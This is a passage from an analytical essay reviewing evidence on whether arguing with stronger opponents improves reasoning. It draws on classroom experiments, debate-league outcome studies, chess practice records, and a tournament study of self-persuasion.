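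Papathomas's closest look at a single student, Student A, raises a similar question. Early in the year, an adult told Student A and a partner that "Just because they are poor does not necessarily mean that they can't fight". Months later, in the capital punishment debate, Student A wrote that "Just because someone does serious crime doesn't mean they are a murderer". Papathomas acknowledges that the student picked up the phrase from an adult, but argues that using it correctly on a new topic requires understanding the logic. That seems right here, because the opponent had confused serious crime with murder. But a student can attach the phrase to almost any claim, including a well-supported one.

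### Shorter experiments with the same method

Mayweg-Paus, Macagno and Kuhn (2015), in *Developing Argumentation Strategies in Electronic Dialogs*, had tried the idea earlier on a smaller scale. Their 54 students, aged 11 to 13, already had experience of arguing with classmates. The students worked in 27 pairs, and some pairs argued with an adult in the second, fourth and sixth of their dialogues on a topic. The researchers compared how the pairs argued against classmates in the third and fifth dialogues.

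Between those two dialogues, the share of undermining points rose from 22% to 46% among pairs who had just argued with an adult, and from 16% to 21% among the other pairs. By the fifth dialogue the groups were 1.12 standard deviations apart, a very large effect for an exercise that lasted about 25 minutes. Other kinds of counterargument didn't change significantly.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The third dialogue was meant as a baseline, but the pairs in the adult group had already met an adult in the second. The difference in improvement between the groups was barely significant (p = .05). The paper gives the size of the adult group as 16 pairs in one place and 11 in another. It includes no test of whether the change lasted or carried over to another topic, which Papathomas later tried to find out.

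Mayweg-Paus and colleagues think the students learned more than a tactic, because undermining an argument requires working out what it assumes. The speed of the change suggests a more modest explanation, that most of these students could probably already spot an unstated assumption and learned from the adult that pointing it out was effective.

The third experiment took place online during the pandemic. Halpern (2022), in *Youth Apprenticeship in Reasoned Discourse*, recruited 64 students about to enter grades six to nine for a four-week workshop of 20 daily sessions, with a new topic each week. Students argued alone and anonymously, so Halpern could follow individuals instead of pairs. For 26 students, chosen at random, an adult replaced the student partner in about half the dialogues. The other 38 argued with fellow students.

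Halpern's adults spent more time asking questions than Papathomas's did. They first explored the student's view, often by asking "How do we know?", and then challenged its factual basis or asked whether the conclusion followed. They gave arguments for their own side when the student asked for them. The students didn't know which partners were adults, but they rated the adults as better arguers, giving them an average of 75 out of 100, compared with 66 for other students. So the gap in skill was noticeable, but apparently not overwhelming.

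Halpern compared each student's first dialogue with a final one on a new topic, whether the United States should deport undocumented immigrants. In the final dialogue, every student argued with a researcher who gave the same series of reasons, which made the results easier to compare than in Papathomas's transfer task. Students who had practised with adults undermined the researcher's arguments 3.5 times on average, and the others 1.4 times. All 21 students from the adult group who completed this dialogue undermined an argument at least once, compared with 17 of 26 from the other group.

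The adult group also made more comments about the discussion itself, such as pointing out that neither side had any statistics. But it had no significant advantage in critiques, questions, use of evidence, or concessions to the other side. Its members made about 20 points each in the final dialogue, compared with 11 in the other group, so some of the extra undermining may reflect longer contributions. Seventeen of the 64 students never took part in the final dialogue, and they may have differed from those who did.

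The groups' essays differed much less. After the third week, students wrote about whether scientists should experiment on animals, a topic they had just debated, and the groups did not differ significantly on any measure. They also wrote an essay on the immigration topic, in which the adult group made about two and a half times as many points against the opposing position (p = .02). This was the only significant result among the 19 such comparisons Halpern ran across the two essays. Chance alone would produce about one even if the adults had made no difference.

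Four weeks may have been too short for the dialogues to affect students' writing. The students may also have improved specifically at answering what an opponent had just said, which an essay doesn't require. The experiment is good evidence that students improved in dialogue, but only weak evidence that they reasoned differently alone.

### What the adults did differently

The adults in these experiments gave the students a model to copy by arguing against them. None of the adults stopped to explain what undermining was or why an argument had failed, as the economist in the earlier example might. The students worked out the tactics, or at least picked them up, by having the tactics used against them.

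They seem to have picked up whatever they met most often:

| Experiment | Dialogues with an adult before the last measurement | What the adults did | Where students gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayweg-Paus and colleagues | 2 | Mostly undermining (55% of points), with some critiques | Undermining |
| Papathomas | 9 | More critiques (46%) than undermining (36%) | Critiques |
| Halpern | About half of the workshop's dialogues | Asked for evidence and questioned whether conclusions followed | Undermining and comments about the discussion |

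In Papathomas's experiment, undermining remained rare even after a year, never exceeding about 6% of the adult group's points on average, although the students had far more practice with adults than those in the 2015 study. Papathomas attributes this to the students' weak arguing skills at the start, and suggests that educational disadvantage may explain some of the difference from the earlier study. That may be part of the explanation, but the pattern in the table also fits imitation. If students copy a strong opponent, what they learn depends on how that opponent argues, so an adult who won by bluffing might have taught them to bluff.

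The adults and classmates also differed in more than skill. Papathomas asked the adults to challenge the students' reasoning as often as possible, and 98% of the adults' points were counterarguments. Without such instructions, twelve-year-olds wander off the subject, repeat themselves and ignore awkward questions. A classmate with the same instructions as the adults might have produced some of the same improvement. To separate the effect of skill from that of the instructions, an experimenter would have to give weaker partners the same instructions, which none of these studies did.

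The adults' advantage lay mainly in their skill at arguing rather than their knowledge of the subject. In one exchange from the 2015 study, the adult argued that misbehaving students should stay at school, where counsellors could help them. The students asked how the adult knew there were any counsellors. "All schools have counselors or advisors", the adult replied, without giving evidence. The adults also took whichever side the students had rejected, so students had no particular reason to end up with truer beliefs after such a conversation. None of the three experiments checked whether they did, and most of the topics have no agreed answer to check against.

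It is also unclear how the students would have responded if they had known they were arguing with an adult. They might have paid closer attention, or been too intimidated to try. Halpern cites an experiment by Asterhan and Babichenko in which undergraduates improved more when they believed their partner was a computer than when they believed it was another student. In both cases, the partner was a person working for the researchers. Halpern suggests that people may be more open to criticism when they have less to fear socially. Someone who seeks out a well-known expert to argue with would lose that advantage.

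### How far students get with classmates

Students do not need a stronger partner to improve at arguing. In *Argue With Me*, Iordanou and Rapanta (2021) reviewed 29 studies of the curriculum in five countries. In most of the studies, students argued only against other students. They report consistent gains in counterargument and the use of evidence, often on topics the students had not practised.

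One of the longest trials they cover followed students in an urban American middle school for three years. Two classes used the curriculum and argued with classmates, while a third class discussed similar issues under a teacher's direction and wrote more essays, 14 a year instead of four. At the start and after each year, everyone wrote about whether schools should pay experienced teachers more. At first, 35% of the students in both groups argued against the position they rejected. The rest gave reasons only for their own side, or no real reasons.

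After three years the proportion had risen to 79% among students who argued with each other and fallen to 29% in the comparison class. In an essay on assisted dying, which the students hadn't written about before, the proportions were 73% and 29%. A smaller group from the following year improved almost as much in two years. The original trial had only three classes, so something peculiar to the comparison class could have affected its results. However, students at another school with a similar intake did no better on the assisted dying essay, at 24%.

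This was a much broader change than anything in Halpern's essays, but the two can't be compared directly. The three-year trial compared debating with classmates to ordinary teaching, whereas Halpern compared debating with adults to debating with classmates, so both of Halpern's groups were already getting most of the treatment tested in the trial. The results suggest that debating with equals produces much of the improvement and that a skilled adult speeds it up. Nobody followed the students for long enough to see whether those who argued only with classmates would have caught up.

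Students can benefit from an equal as a teammate as well as an opponent. In another study from Iordanou and Rapanta's review, students worked with a partner on their own side while arguing against a different pair. They gained from a partner of equal ability as well as from an unequal one, because equals could take turns helping each other. Vygotsky, by contrast, emphasized the more capable partner.

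Whether a partner disagrees may matter, as well as how skilled they are. Iordanou and Kuhn gave two groups of young adolescents the same evidence on a scientific topic. One group discussed it with students who held the opposite view, the other with students who agreed. The first group later used evidence better in their essays, including on a topic they hadn't discussed. Because the groups differed in whether their partners disagreed, the experiment doesn't quite support Iordanou and Rapanta's conclusion that arguing to persuade works better than collaborating. Felton and colleagues paired students who disagreed and varied only their goal, and the pairs who sought consensus wrote better arguments than those who tried to persuade each other.

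Some studies in the review come closer to testing knowledge. Eleventh-graders who debated climate change cited their sources more accurately than students who spent the same time reading the same material. In Portugal, 145 students improved their written answers to questions in science, history and other subjects after their teachers adopted the curriculum, although the review doesn't mention a comparison group. In both cases the students argued with other students, so neither study tested the effect of the opponent's strength.

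The wider literature has the same gap. Rapanta and Felton (2021), in *Learning to Argue Through Dialogue*, examined 143 studies and found that researchers define success in different ways and don't always compare their methods with ordinary teaching. They also warn that students may start trying to win regardless of how good their arguments are. Researchers who count counterarguments could easily mistake this for progress.

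### Problems with a right answer

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether discussion makes people more accurate. Michelle Smith and colleagues used such questions in a university genetics course in 2009. Students answered a multiple-choice question alone, discussed it with their neighbours and answered it again. More of them were right after the discussion, but they might just have copied whoever seemed to know. So the researchers gave them a second question, which tested the same concept in a different form, to answer alone.

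The students did better on this new question too, which copying can't easily explain. On hard questions, so few students started with the right answer that some who got the second question right must have been in groups where nobody knew the answer to the first. The researchers inferred this from the overall numbers instead of tracking each group. The result is still good evidence that people can become more accurate by talking to equals, at least when they are studying the subject and the question has a definite answer. However, the students were trying to solve a problem together and had no assigned side to defend.

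In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier, one of the originators of the argumentative theory of reasoning, studied what happens when someone in a group knows the answer. They used reasoning problems whose solutions people can recognise as correct once someone explains them. Participants who had answered wrongly often changed their minds when they read an argument for the right answer, but hardly anyone switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In group discussions, the person with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others, even if somebody else was more confident. Many participants then solved new problems of the same type on their own.

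In these groups the most useful partner was the one who had solved that particular problem, whether or not they were generally cleverer or better at debating. Their advantage was also an argument that the others could check for themselves. The worry about expert persuaders is weakest in this situation, but a beginner can verify few arguments about ancient history or trade policy in a minute.

When people can't check the answer, discussion can make their reasoning worse. In 1992 the psychologist Jonathan Tudge published a study of children aged five to nine who had to predict which way a balance beam would tip. They worked alone or with a partner whose understanding was less advanced, equal or more advanced, and they did not see whether their predictions were right. In later tests taken alone, children who had worked with a partner were about as likely to have regressed to a poorer way of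 reasoning as to have advanced to a better one, and the change tended to last.

The outcome depended on the quality of the reasoning that the two children settled on together. A more advanced partner could help by introducing a better rule, but a child with a better rule could also abandon it for a worse one. Young children predicting the movement of a beam may not be a good guide to how adults argue about politics, and these children weren't competing to win. But Tudge tested them for correct understanding, which none of the experiments with adult opponents did, and found that a more capable partner did not reliably improve it.

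## Evidence from school debate programmes and chess records

The experiments with adult opponents lasted a school year at most. Students can stay in debate leagues for longer and face many different opponents, and school districts hold the test scores of thousands of debaters. But those students chose to debate rather than being assigned to it, which makes their records hard to interpret.

### Who joins a debate team

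In *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-Going*, Schueler and Larned (2023) studied 3,515 students who debated at Boston's public schools between 2008 and 2017. In elementary school, these students had already scored higher in reading than the classmates who never joined a team. They also attended school more regularly and were less likely to receive special education. These earlier differences, rather than debate, might explain any later advantage over those classmates on a reading test.

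Statisticians call this selection. It often favours the debaters, but not always, since those in Boston were also poorer on average than classmates who didn't debate. Education Week (2009) reported that debaters in an earlier study by the epidemiologist Briana Mezuk also started with stronger academic records than other students, though their records were still weak by state standards.

Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in school records, but not directly for how much a student likes arguing or whether a parent is willing to drive them to tournaments.

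### The same students with and without debate

The Boston Debate League supports after-school teams in policy debate, an American format in which pairs of students spend the whole year on one topic, such as arms sales or immigration. They research it, write proposals and defend or attack them in rounds of 75 to 90 minutes. The typical debater in the study started in ninth grade, at about 14, and most stayed for only one year.

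To deal with selection, Schueler and Larned used student fixed effects, a method that compares each student's scores in debating years with the same student's scores in other years. In its simplest form, the model is

score = a + b × D + e

where a is the student's usual level, D is 1 in a debating year and 0 otherwise, b is the effect of debate, and e is everything else that affects the score that year. Subtracting one year's score from another's removes a, because it is the same in both. Differences between students that never change, such as a childhood full of books, therefore can't distort the estimate of b.

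In an invented example, a student called Ana scores 0.5 standard deviations above average before she joins the debate team and 0.6 above in her debating year. Another student, Ben, never joins and always scores 0.4 below average. Comparing the two in Ana's debating year would suggest that debate raised her score by a full standard deviation, but it rose by only 0.1 after she joined.

The Boston students' English scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in the years they debated. That gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Schueler and Larned equate it to 68% of a year's learning, a figure that sounds larger because ninth-graders' reading scores typically rise by only 0.19 standard deviations in a year. Brookings' *How competitive debate can improve public education* adds that the average reading intervention tested in a randomised trial raises scores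 by 0.05 standard deviations. This comparison somewhat favours debate, because a study of volunteers may leave in advantages that a randomised trial removes.

*Resolved*, Schueler and Larned's article for general readers in Education Next, breaks down the gains by earlier reading level and years of debate. Students in the bottom quarter for reading in elementary school gained 0.24 standard deviations, while the best readers gained 0.10. Students who debated for one year gained 0.10 and those who debated for four gained 0.14, so most of the benefit seems to have come early, although the few students who started in middle school and debated for five years gained 0.36.

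Gains also varied by reading skill. Scores rose by 0.10 on questions that required comprehension and analysis, such as finding the evidence for a claim, and by 0.06 on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. The second gain is more than half the first, so the figures support a milder claim than the one in AERA's press release, *Study*, which describes the impact as "almost entirely concentrated" in the more analytical skills.

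### What could still explain the gain

Fixed effects control only for a student's traits that stay the same. If Ana joined the team in the year she became serious about school, her scores might have risen anyway, and the rise would be wrongly counted as an effect of debate. Millimet, an economist, warns that this problem gets worse as the records get longer, because a trait that is stable over two years may change over ten.

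Schueler and Larned found little change in debaters' maths scores. Students who had suddenly started working harder should have improved in maths as well as English, so a general burst of motivation is a less likely explanation for the improvement in English. They also repeated the analysis without the students who had started debating in ninth grade, some of whom might have chosen their high school for its debate team, and the results hardly changed.

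The check wouldn't detect a change that affected only reading. A student might join because they had become interested in politics and started reading the news, or because their new English teacher also coached the team. Either could raise English scores without raising maths scores, and could improve analysis more than punctuation.

The estimate may also be too low. If debating in ninth grade improves Ana's reading for the rest of school, her scores in later years without debate will be higher too, so comparing them with her debating year would understate the benefit.

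The result also applies to a particular group. Re-examining Head Start, the American preschool programme, Grosz shows that fixed-effects estimates can rest on an unrepresentative part of the sample, because they use only groups with both treated and untreated members. In the Boston study, each student's school years form a group, so the estimate depends on students with test scores from years when they debated and years when they didn't. These students all volunteered to debate, and Schueler and Larned say they can't tell what would happen if schools required everyone to do it.

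### The college results

Because a student finishes high school only once, the researchers instead studied graduation and college enrolment by comparing debaters with demographically similar students at schools without a debate team. Within two years of their expected graduation, 53% of debaters had enrolled in college, compared with 41% of the others. Most of the difference came from four-year colleges. Debaters were also more likely to finish high school within five years (80% compared with 68%).

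An advantage of comparing debaters with students at schools without a debate team is that some of those students would have joined one if they could, though many would not have. Teenagers who give up evenings and weekends for an academic competition were perhaps already more likely to apply to college than others with the same test scores and family income.

Schueler and Larned acknowledge that selection could explain some or all of the college effect, and they say its size is a reason for caution. Even if the effect is real, better reasoning may not be the cause. Tournaments are often held on college campuses and judged by current or former college debaters, and a student who has spent several Saturdays at a university may find it easier to imagine going to one.

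### A larger study in Houston

*Debate Participation Increases College Readiness*, by Tomohiro Ko and Briana Mezuk, followed 35,788 high-school students in Houston, including 1,145 debaters. Ko and Mezuk had also carried out the earlier study that Education Week reported. To account for differences between students who join debate and those who don't, they used demographic information and eighth-grade test results to estimate each student's probability of joining, called a propensity score. They could then compare debaters with non-debaters who looked equally likely to join.

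Suppose two students each had a 5% chance of joining, and only one did. Comparing their later grades is fair if the reason only one joined was unrelated to those grades, such as a clash with football practice, but not if the one who joined was more ambitious in a way that eighth-grade tests didn't pick up.

After this adjustment, the debaters' grade point average was 0.66 points higher, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. They scored 57 points higher in reading and writing on the SAT, the college entrance exam, and 52 points higher in maths. These are big differences, but the maths result is suspicious. In Boston, the lack of a clear gain in maths was part of the evidence that debate had caused the gain in English. Mezuk's earlier study also found gains in English and reading but not in maths or science. Debate may have made the Houston students work harder in every subject, but a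 simpler explanation is that they were already more motivated than the comparison students.

Ko and Mezuk also report surprisingly narrow margins of error for the SAT scores, about two points either way. SAT section scores typically have a standard deviation of around 100, so the average for 1,145 students would have a margin of nearly six points. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce that, but probably not to two. Margins of error also cover only chance variation, and a large sample does not remove selection bias. According to DebateUS's *Research on the Positive Impact of Debate*, the researchers worked in partnership with Houston's debate league and the national association of such leagues. Both partners would like debate to work, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

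Boston's is the stronger study, despite having a tenth as many students, because its comparison removes stable differences that nobody measured.

### Tests of critical thinking

Reading scores are an indirect measure of reasoning, so some researchers have given debaters tests of critical thinking instead. In 1999, Mike Allen and colleagues combined 17 studies of training in communication skills, including public speaking, argumentation and debate. *Debate as an educational tool* (2013) reports that they found improvements in critical thinking whichever test or research design the studies used. The biggest improvement came with forensics, the American term for competitive speech and debate.

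This held for both of the main designs, which is somewhat reassuring because they have different weaknesses. A cross-sectional study compares debaters with other students at a single time, so the debaters may have reasoned better before they ever joined. A longitudinal study tests the same students before and after debating, but they also grow older and take other classes in between. Both weaknesses tend to make debate look better than it is, however, and a meta-analysis can average out chance differences between studies but not a bias that most of them share.

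*Developing Critical Thinking Skills in High Ability Adolescents* (Walker and Kettler, 2020) reports on 17 students, aged about 13, who were tested before and after a 12-week debate course. Their average score on the Cornell Critical Thinking Test, which covers skills such as deduction and recognising assumptions, rose from 47.4 to 49.7 out of 71, an effect size of 0.40 standard deviations. The effect was almost the same on a second measure, for which students analysed pairs of opposing magazine articles. A before-and-after study this small can establish little.

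The 95% confidence interval for the Cornell result runs from −0.28 to 1.07, so the data are compatible with a small decline or a very large improvement. There was no control group, and the students took the same form of the test twice. Their scores on the article tasks also seemed to rise gradually within each set of six, and Walker and Kettler accept that practice at the tasks may explain the gains. The headline figure for 12 weeks in this classroom is three times the one for debating in Boston, but these weaknesses make the comparison unreliable.

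The two studies also disagree about who benefits most. The weakest readers gained most in Boston, while Walker and Kettler's seven high-ability students pulled slightly further ahead of their ten classmates, gaining 2.9 points on the Cornell test compared with 2.0. With only 17 students, that difference is much too small to support a theory.

One of Walker and Kettler's students reported getting better at spotting other people's bad arguments, and also noticing when "my stance here isn't really supported" and having to change it. The tests don't measure that second habit. Former debaters often say that debate taught them the opposite habit. Walker and Kettler interviewed only the four students whose scores had improved most, and one teenager's account can't show how common either habit is.

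### Everything that comes with joining

Even a perfect study of this kind would measure the effect of joining a debate programme, which includes more than facing an opponent. Boston's debaters read social science research, write arguments, work with a coach and a partner, and speak in public. Any of these could raise a reading score. A student who did the research but never attended a tournament might gain as much.

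Opponents probably contribute something to the reading gains. In policy debate they hand over texts as evidence, and a debater has to read, understand and answer them within minutes. A stronger opponent might bring harder texts and use them better. But none of these studies compares debaters who met stronger opponents with similar debaters who met weaker ones, so the gains are evidence for joining a team but not for seeking stronger opponents.

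A debate league may already have the records to investigate whether facing stronger opponents helps. If it has drawn opponents at random for the first rounds of each tournament, some debaters will have faced much tougher opposition than others by chance. Researchers could check whether those debaters improved more over the season.

### Playing and studying in chess

Chess platforms record every game, both players' ratings, and what players do between games. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, followed 44,213 Chess.com players through time-stamped records of their activity and results to test the value of deliberate practice. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues defined deliberate practice in 1993 as highly structured activity with the explicit goal of improving performance. A chess player might solve puzzles, take lessons or review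 finished games.

The players spent more than 90% of their time on games, but activity in line with deliberate practice was associated with 3.61 times as much rating improvement as the same amount of playing. Some kinds of practice were associated with more improvement than others.

Even with this ratio, games could account for most of a player's improvement. If the ratio applied to every hour, and players spent 90% of their hours on games, about 71% of their improvement would come from games. A player who stopped playing and only studied would not necessarily improve 3.61 times as fast, because study may help only people who have games in which to use it.

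Selection matters here too, since players chose how to spend their time. Four Stanford students analysed 96,000 Chess.com users. Beginners who paid for a subscription gained 49 points more than those who didn't, according to TarjeiJS's *New Study Reveals How To Best Improve On Chess.com*, published on the company's own site. The students concluded that subscribing "results in significant rating improvement". But people who have decided to get better at chess are also more likely to pay for lessons, and their determination could explain some of the gain. Those who solved puzzles in the 2026 study may also have been more determined to improve.

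Earlier research on serious players is divided. Burgoyne (2019) describes a 2005 study in which hours of serious study predicted chess ratings better than tournament play or formal instruction. In *The Role of Practice in Chess*, Campitelli and Gobet surveyed 104 players and found that practice with other people predicted high-level skill better than practice alone. Both studies relied on players' memories of how they spent their time, whereas the 2026 study used a log.

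### The strength of chess opponents

The abstract of *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* doesn't report whether stronger opponents helped players more than weaker ones. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) notes that Lichess and other online platforms pair people with similar ratings. Ordinary online games therefore include relatively few in which one player is much stronger, so they aren't well suited to answering the question.

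In *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess*, Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira looked at opponents' strength in the records of 826 regular Lichess players from 2013 to 2015. They counted a game as an "optimal challenge" if the player had a 35% to 65% chance of winning, which under the Elo formula means an opponent rated within about 108 points of the player. They tried to predict which players would be fast learners, defined as the top quarter on a score of rating growth adjusted for the player's existing rating.

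Players with a larger share of even games were *less* likely to be fast learners. Yet they did better on tactical efficiency, a measure of how quickly a player gets a clear advantage in games they go on to win. Meireles and colleagues conclude that well-matched opponents help indirectly, by improving tactics. But they used the rating gap between players both to adjust tactical efficiency and to decide which games were even, so at least part of the connection could result from how the measures were calculated.

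The categories also can't show whether it is better to play stronger or weaker opponents, because they ignore the direction of the rating gap. An opponent 100 points stronger or weaker counts as even, and one 300 points stronger or weaker falls outside the range. Someone who always lost to masters would look the same in the analysis as someone who always beat beginners.

*How to improve at chess*, a study from an American middle school, more directly tested the usual advice to play stronger opponents. Among more than 1,250 Lichess players over six months, those who played a larger proportion of higher-rated opponents improved less. This is weak evidence against the advice, because the cause may be that players who improve quickly overtake some of their regular opponents and so have fewer higher-rated ones.

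What players do after losing may matter more than whom they lose to. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examined Lichess players who had played against computer programs and could have a computer analyse the games afterward. Players who analysed their losses later played more accurately against people, but those who analysed their wins did not. This too is only a correlation, since players who choose to study their defeats may be unusually determined, but it fits the idea that a loss is most useful when the loser finds out what went wrong.

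Debaters have a harder time than chess players finding out what they got wrong. A chess program can identify the move that lost the game, but a debater who asks why they lost learns what one panel of judges found persuasive, not which side was right.

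## What tournaments do to debaters' beliefs and what audiences reward

People who have to argue for a position often come to believe it, which researchers call self-persuasion. In a debate, this can happen before the judge gives a verdict. Seeking stronger opponents may increase the effect, because debaters who expect a hard argument may build a more thorough case for their own side and end up more convinced by it.

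### Self-persuasion in the laboratory

In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people a dollar to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. They later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who received no money. People paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. A common explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while those who had lied for a dollar found it easier to decide that the task wasn't so bad.

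Later experiments came closer to debating. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate a settlement in a mock trial. Some learned their side before reading the case, and others learned it afterwards. The first group disagreed more about what settlement would be fair, by about one standard deviation. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2019, they found an effect about half as large.

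In many of these experiments, someone asked to argue for a claim may take the request as a hint that the claim is true, which would be a sensible inference rather than a bias. Debating tournaments avoid this problem because everyone knows that the organisers assign sides at random.

### A field experiment at four tournaments

Schwardmann and colleagues ran their experiment at two in-person tournaments, in Munich and Rotterdam, and two online ones, hosted from Amsterdam and London. The debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions. They answered one survey before they knew any of the motions. In each round, they answered another after 15 minutes of preparation and a third after the debate, before hearing the result. Because debaters were assigned sides at random, any consistent difference between the sides' answers must come from having to argue for a side.

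One of the motions was that "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement". The researchers measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true. For this motion, the statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, it would help the side that regretted free movement.
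- **Confidence.** Debaters gave the probability that a team on the proposition side would come first in at least half of the other rooms debating the same motion. Their own room didn't count, so their opinion of their own ability shouldn't have affected the answer.
- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided up to 10 euros of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one that suited one of the sides, in this case a group campaigning for free movement.

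The first two answers could win the debater a cash prize. The chance of winning was

w = 1 − (R − r/100)²

where r is the probability the debater reported, in percent, and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer, so the more accurate the answer, the better the odds. The formula also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks a statement is 63% likely to be true has a 76.7% chance of the prize if they say so, but only 69.9% if they exaggerate and say 89%.

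### How the gaps opened and what the debate did to them

In the first survey, the future supporters and opponents of each motion had nearly identical beliefs about the facts, but fifteen minutes of preparation made those beliefs diverge.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence, all four tournaments | 5.9 points | Not measured in person |
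| Confidence, online tournaments only | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charity, on a scale of nine steps | 0.1 steps (not significant) | 0.2 steps |

In the online tournaments, the gap in confidence grew from 6.9 points before the debate to about 8 afterward. The overall pre-debate gap of about 6 points isn't a fair comparison, because the post-debate figure comes only from the online tournaments. Neither the small increase online nor the small decrease in the gap over facts was statistically significant. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap over facts, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

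The debaters seem to have listened to each other. In the online debates, they could name an average of 2.8 arguments for the opposing side beforehand and 3.5 afterwards. Their own side's share of all the arguments they could name fell from 57.0% to 54.5%. They still favoured their own side about as much as before, even though they had learned more arguments against it from opponents who were trying hard to make them. Anyone who recommends strong opponents because they supply good objections has to explain why hearing them made so little difference here.

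How people prepare may be part of the answer. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. The estimate relies on strong assumptions, chiefly that nothing else influenced both the arguments debaters thought of and what they believed. If it is roughly right, most of the bias about facts has another source, so even a debater with a balanced list of arguments could be biased about the facts.

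The effect lasted at least overnight. On the second day of the online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions from the first survey, and the gap was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates. By then nearly everyone had debated at least one unrelated motion. The researchers could not contact the debaters after the tournament, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted a week.

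The effect on factual beliefs also varied by motion. It was more than three times the average on a motion supporting the use of private military companies against terrorism, and close to zero or slightly negative on a few others. A study of only one motion could therefore have greatly overstated the effect or missed it.

### Money, experience and awareness of the bias

A larger prize might have made debaters more accurate if they were merely careless with their answers. Online, the researchers randomly set the prize at either 5 or 50 euros. The larger prize made almost no difference to the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was about 9 points with the small prize and 5 with the large one, but chance could explain the difference. Schwardmann and colleagues describe their results as robust to the tenfold increase. That description fits the factual results better than the confidence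 results, which were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect of money.

Experience made a clearer difference, but only to factual beliefs. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest. The figures were almost the same for debaters who had reached the later stages of tournaments unusually often. Perhaps the experienced debaters knew more of the facts, which left less room for bias, whereas nobody could know who was about to win in the other rooms.

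The study didn't compare the effects of stronger and weaker opponents. These mixed results are its closest test of the advice, since the most successful debaters have usually met the strongest opponents. The confidence results show no sign that those opponents taught them to judge the strength of their own side. The better factual beliefs may have other causes, such as years of reading the news.

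The debating community knew about this bias. Schwardmann and colleagues asked adjudicators at the online tournaments to predict how the two sides would answer. The adjudicators expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, while the actual gap was 7.8, and their prediction for confidence was almost exactly right. Many adjudicators are experienced debaters themselves, so it seems easier for debaters to predict this bias in others than to avoid it.

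Self-persuasion might even help debaters win. Judges gave slightly higher marks to speakers whose beliefs matched their side. This also held for beliefs recorded before the speakers knew the motion, when they couldn't yet have persuaded themselves of their side. Believers may speak with more conviction, or may just know more about their side. But the evidence is weak, because every result was significant only at p < 0.10, not the usual p < 0.05.

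### How much accuracy the debaters lost

The adjudicators also answered the factual questions, without having to argue for either side. Their answers gave them a 69.3% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65.5% for the debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute the difference to self-persuasion, but most of it probably has another cause.

Because sides are random, self-persuasion moves debaters towards the truth about as often as away from it. A gap of 7.8 points means each side moved about 3.9 points from the middle. If everyone moved by that amount, the average chance of winning under the payment formula would fall by only 0.039², or about 0.15 percentage points. The actual difference was almost four percentage points, perhaps because some debaters moved much further than average or because the adjudicators knew more.

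The typical debater and the typical adjudicator both did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have given them a 75% chance of the prize. The questions were about rather obscure statistics, so it's forgivable that people didn't know the answers, but those who knew they were guessing should have stayed closer to 50%. On these questions, overconfidence lowered the debaters' chances of the prize more than the average amount of bias towards their side did.

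Averaged over the three measures, the effect was only 21% of the average in the laboratory studies Schwardmann and colleagues compare it with, which is another reason not to exaggerate the harm. The laboratory effects may be larger because researchers picked topics on which people are easily swayed and because journals were readier to publish large effects. The weak result for charities also lowers the tournament average. For factual beliefs alone, the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 30% of the laboratory average.

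More encouragingly, political differences shrank. Before the debates, people whose politics suited the proposition were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points, and political differences in charitable giving almost disappeared. The margins of error are wide, so the true decrease may have been smaller. Still, the result fits the claim by debate's defenders that arguing both sides makes people more open-minded.

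Schwardmann and colleagues point out that the debate kept reinforcing the assigned side, whereas many speakers had to argue against their own politics. This could explain why political bias shrank but bias towards the assigned side did not. In an ordinary argument, both biases favour the same side. A left-wing student who defends left-wing policies against a conservative economist, for example, might get more from the exchange by sometimes swapping sides.

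### What a vote can show about a debate

Whether practice at winning leads people towards the truth also depends on what makes someone win. In Intelligence Squared US, a public debate series now called Open to Debate, two or three experts argue each side of a motion. The audience votes for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side whose share of the vote grows more wins.

Audience members do change their votes. In an analysis by the political scientist Lee Drutman, published by Open to Debate (2022), the winning side's share of decided voters rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points. But the side that gains on the other wins, so the winner would usually have gained support even if people changed their votes at random.

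The starting vote can also decide the result. On the economics site Econlib, a debater who had won under this system called it "deeply flawed". A speaker can't lose support if nobody agrees with them at the start, and the economist Robin Hanson has found that defending an unpopular position is one of the strongest predictors of victory. The debater also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks implausibly many people begin undecided and then pick a side. Some may be hiding their opinion at first so that their second vote counts as a conversion.

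Vote totals don't show who changed their minds. O'Connell shows in *Winning a Debate* that a side can win the vote even though it loses a larger proportion of its own supporters than its opponents lose of theirs. Suppose 20 people start in favour of a motion and 80 against, and then half of the supporters and a quarter of the opponents change sides. The motion now has 30 supporters, so its side wins by gaining ten votes, even though the other side converted twice as large a share of the people it had to persuade.

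### Content and style

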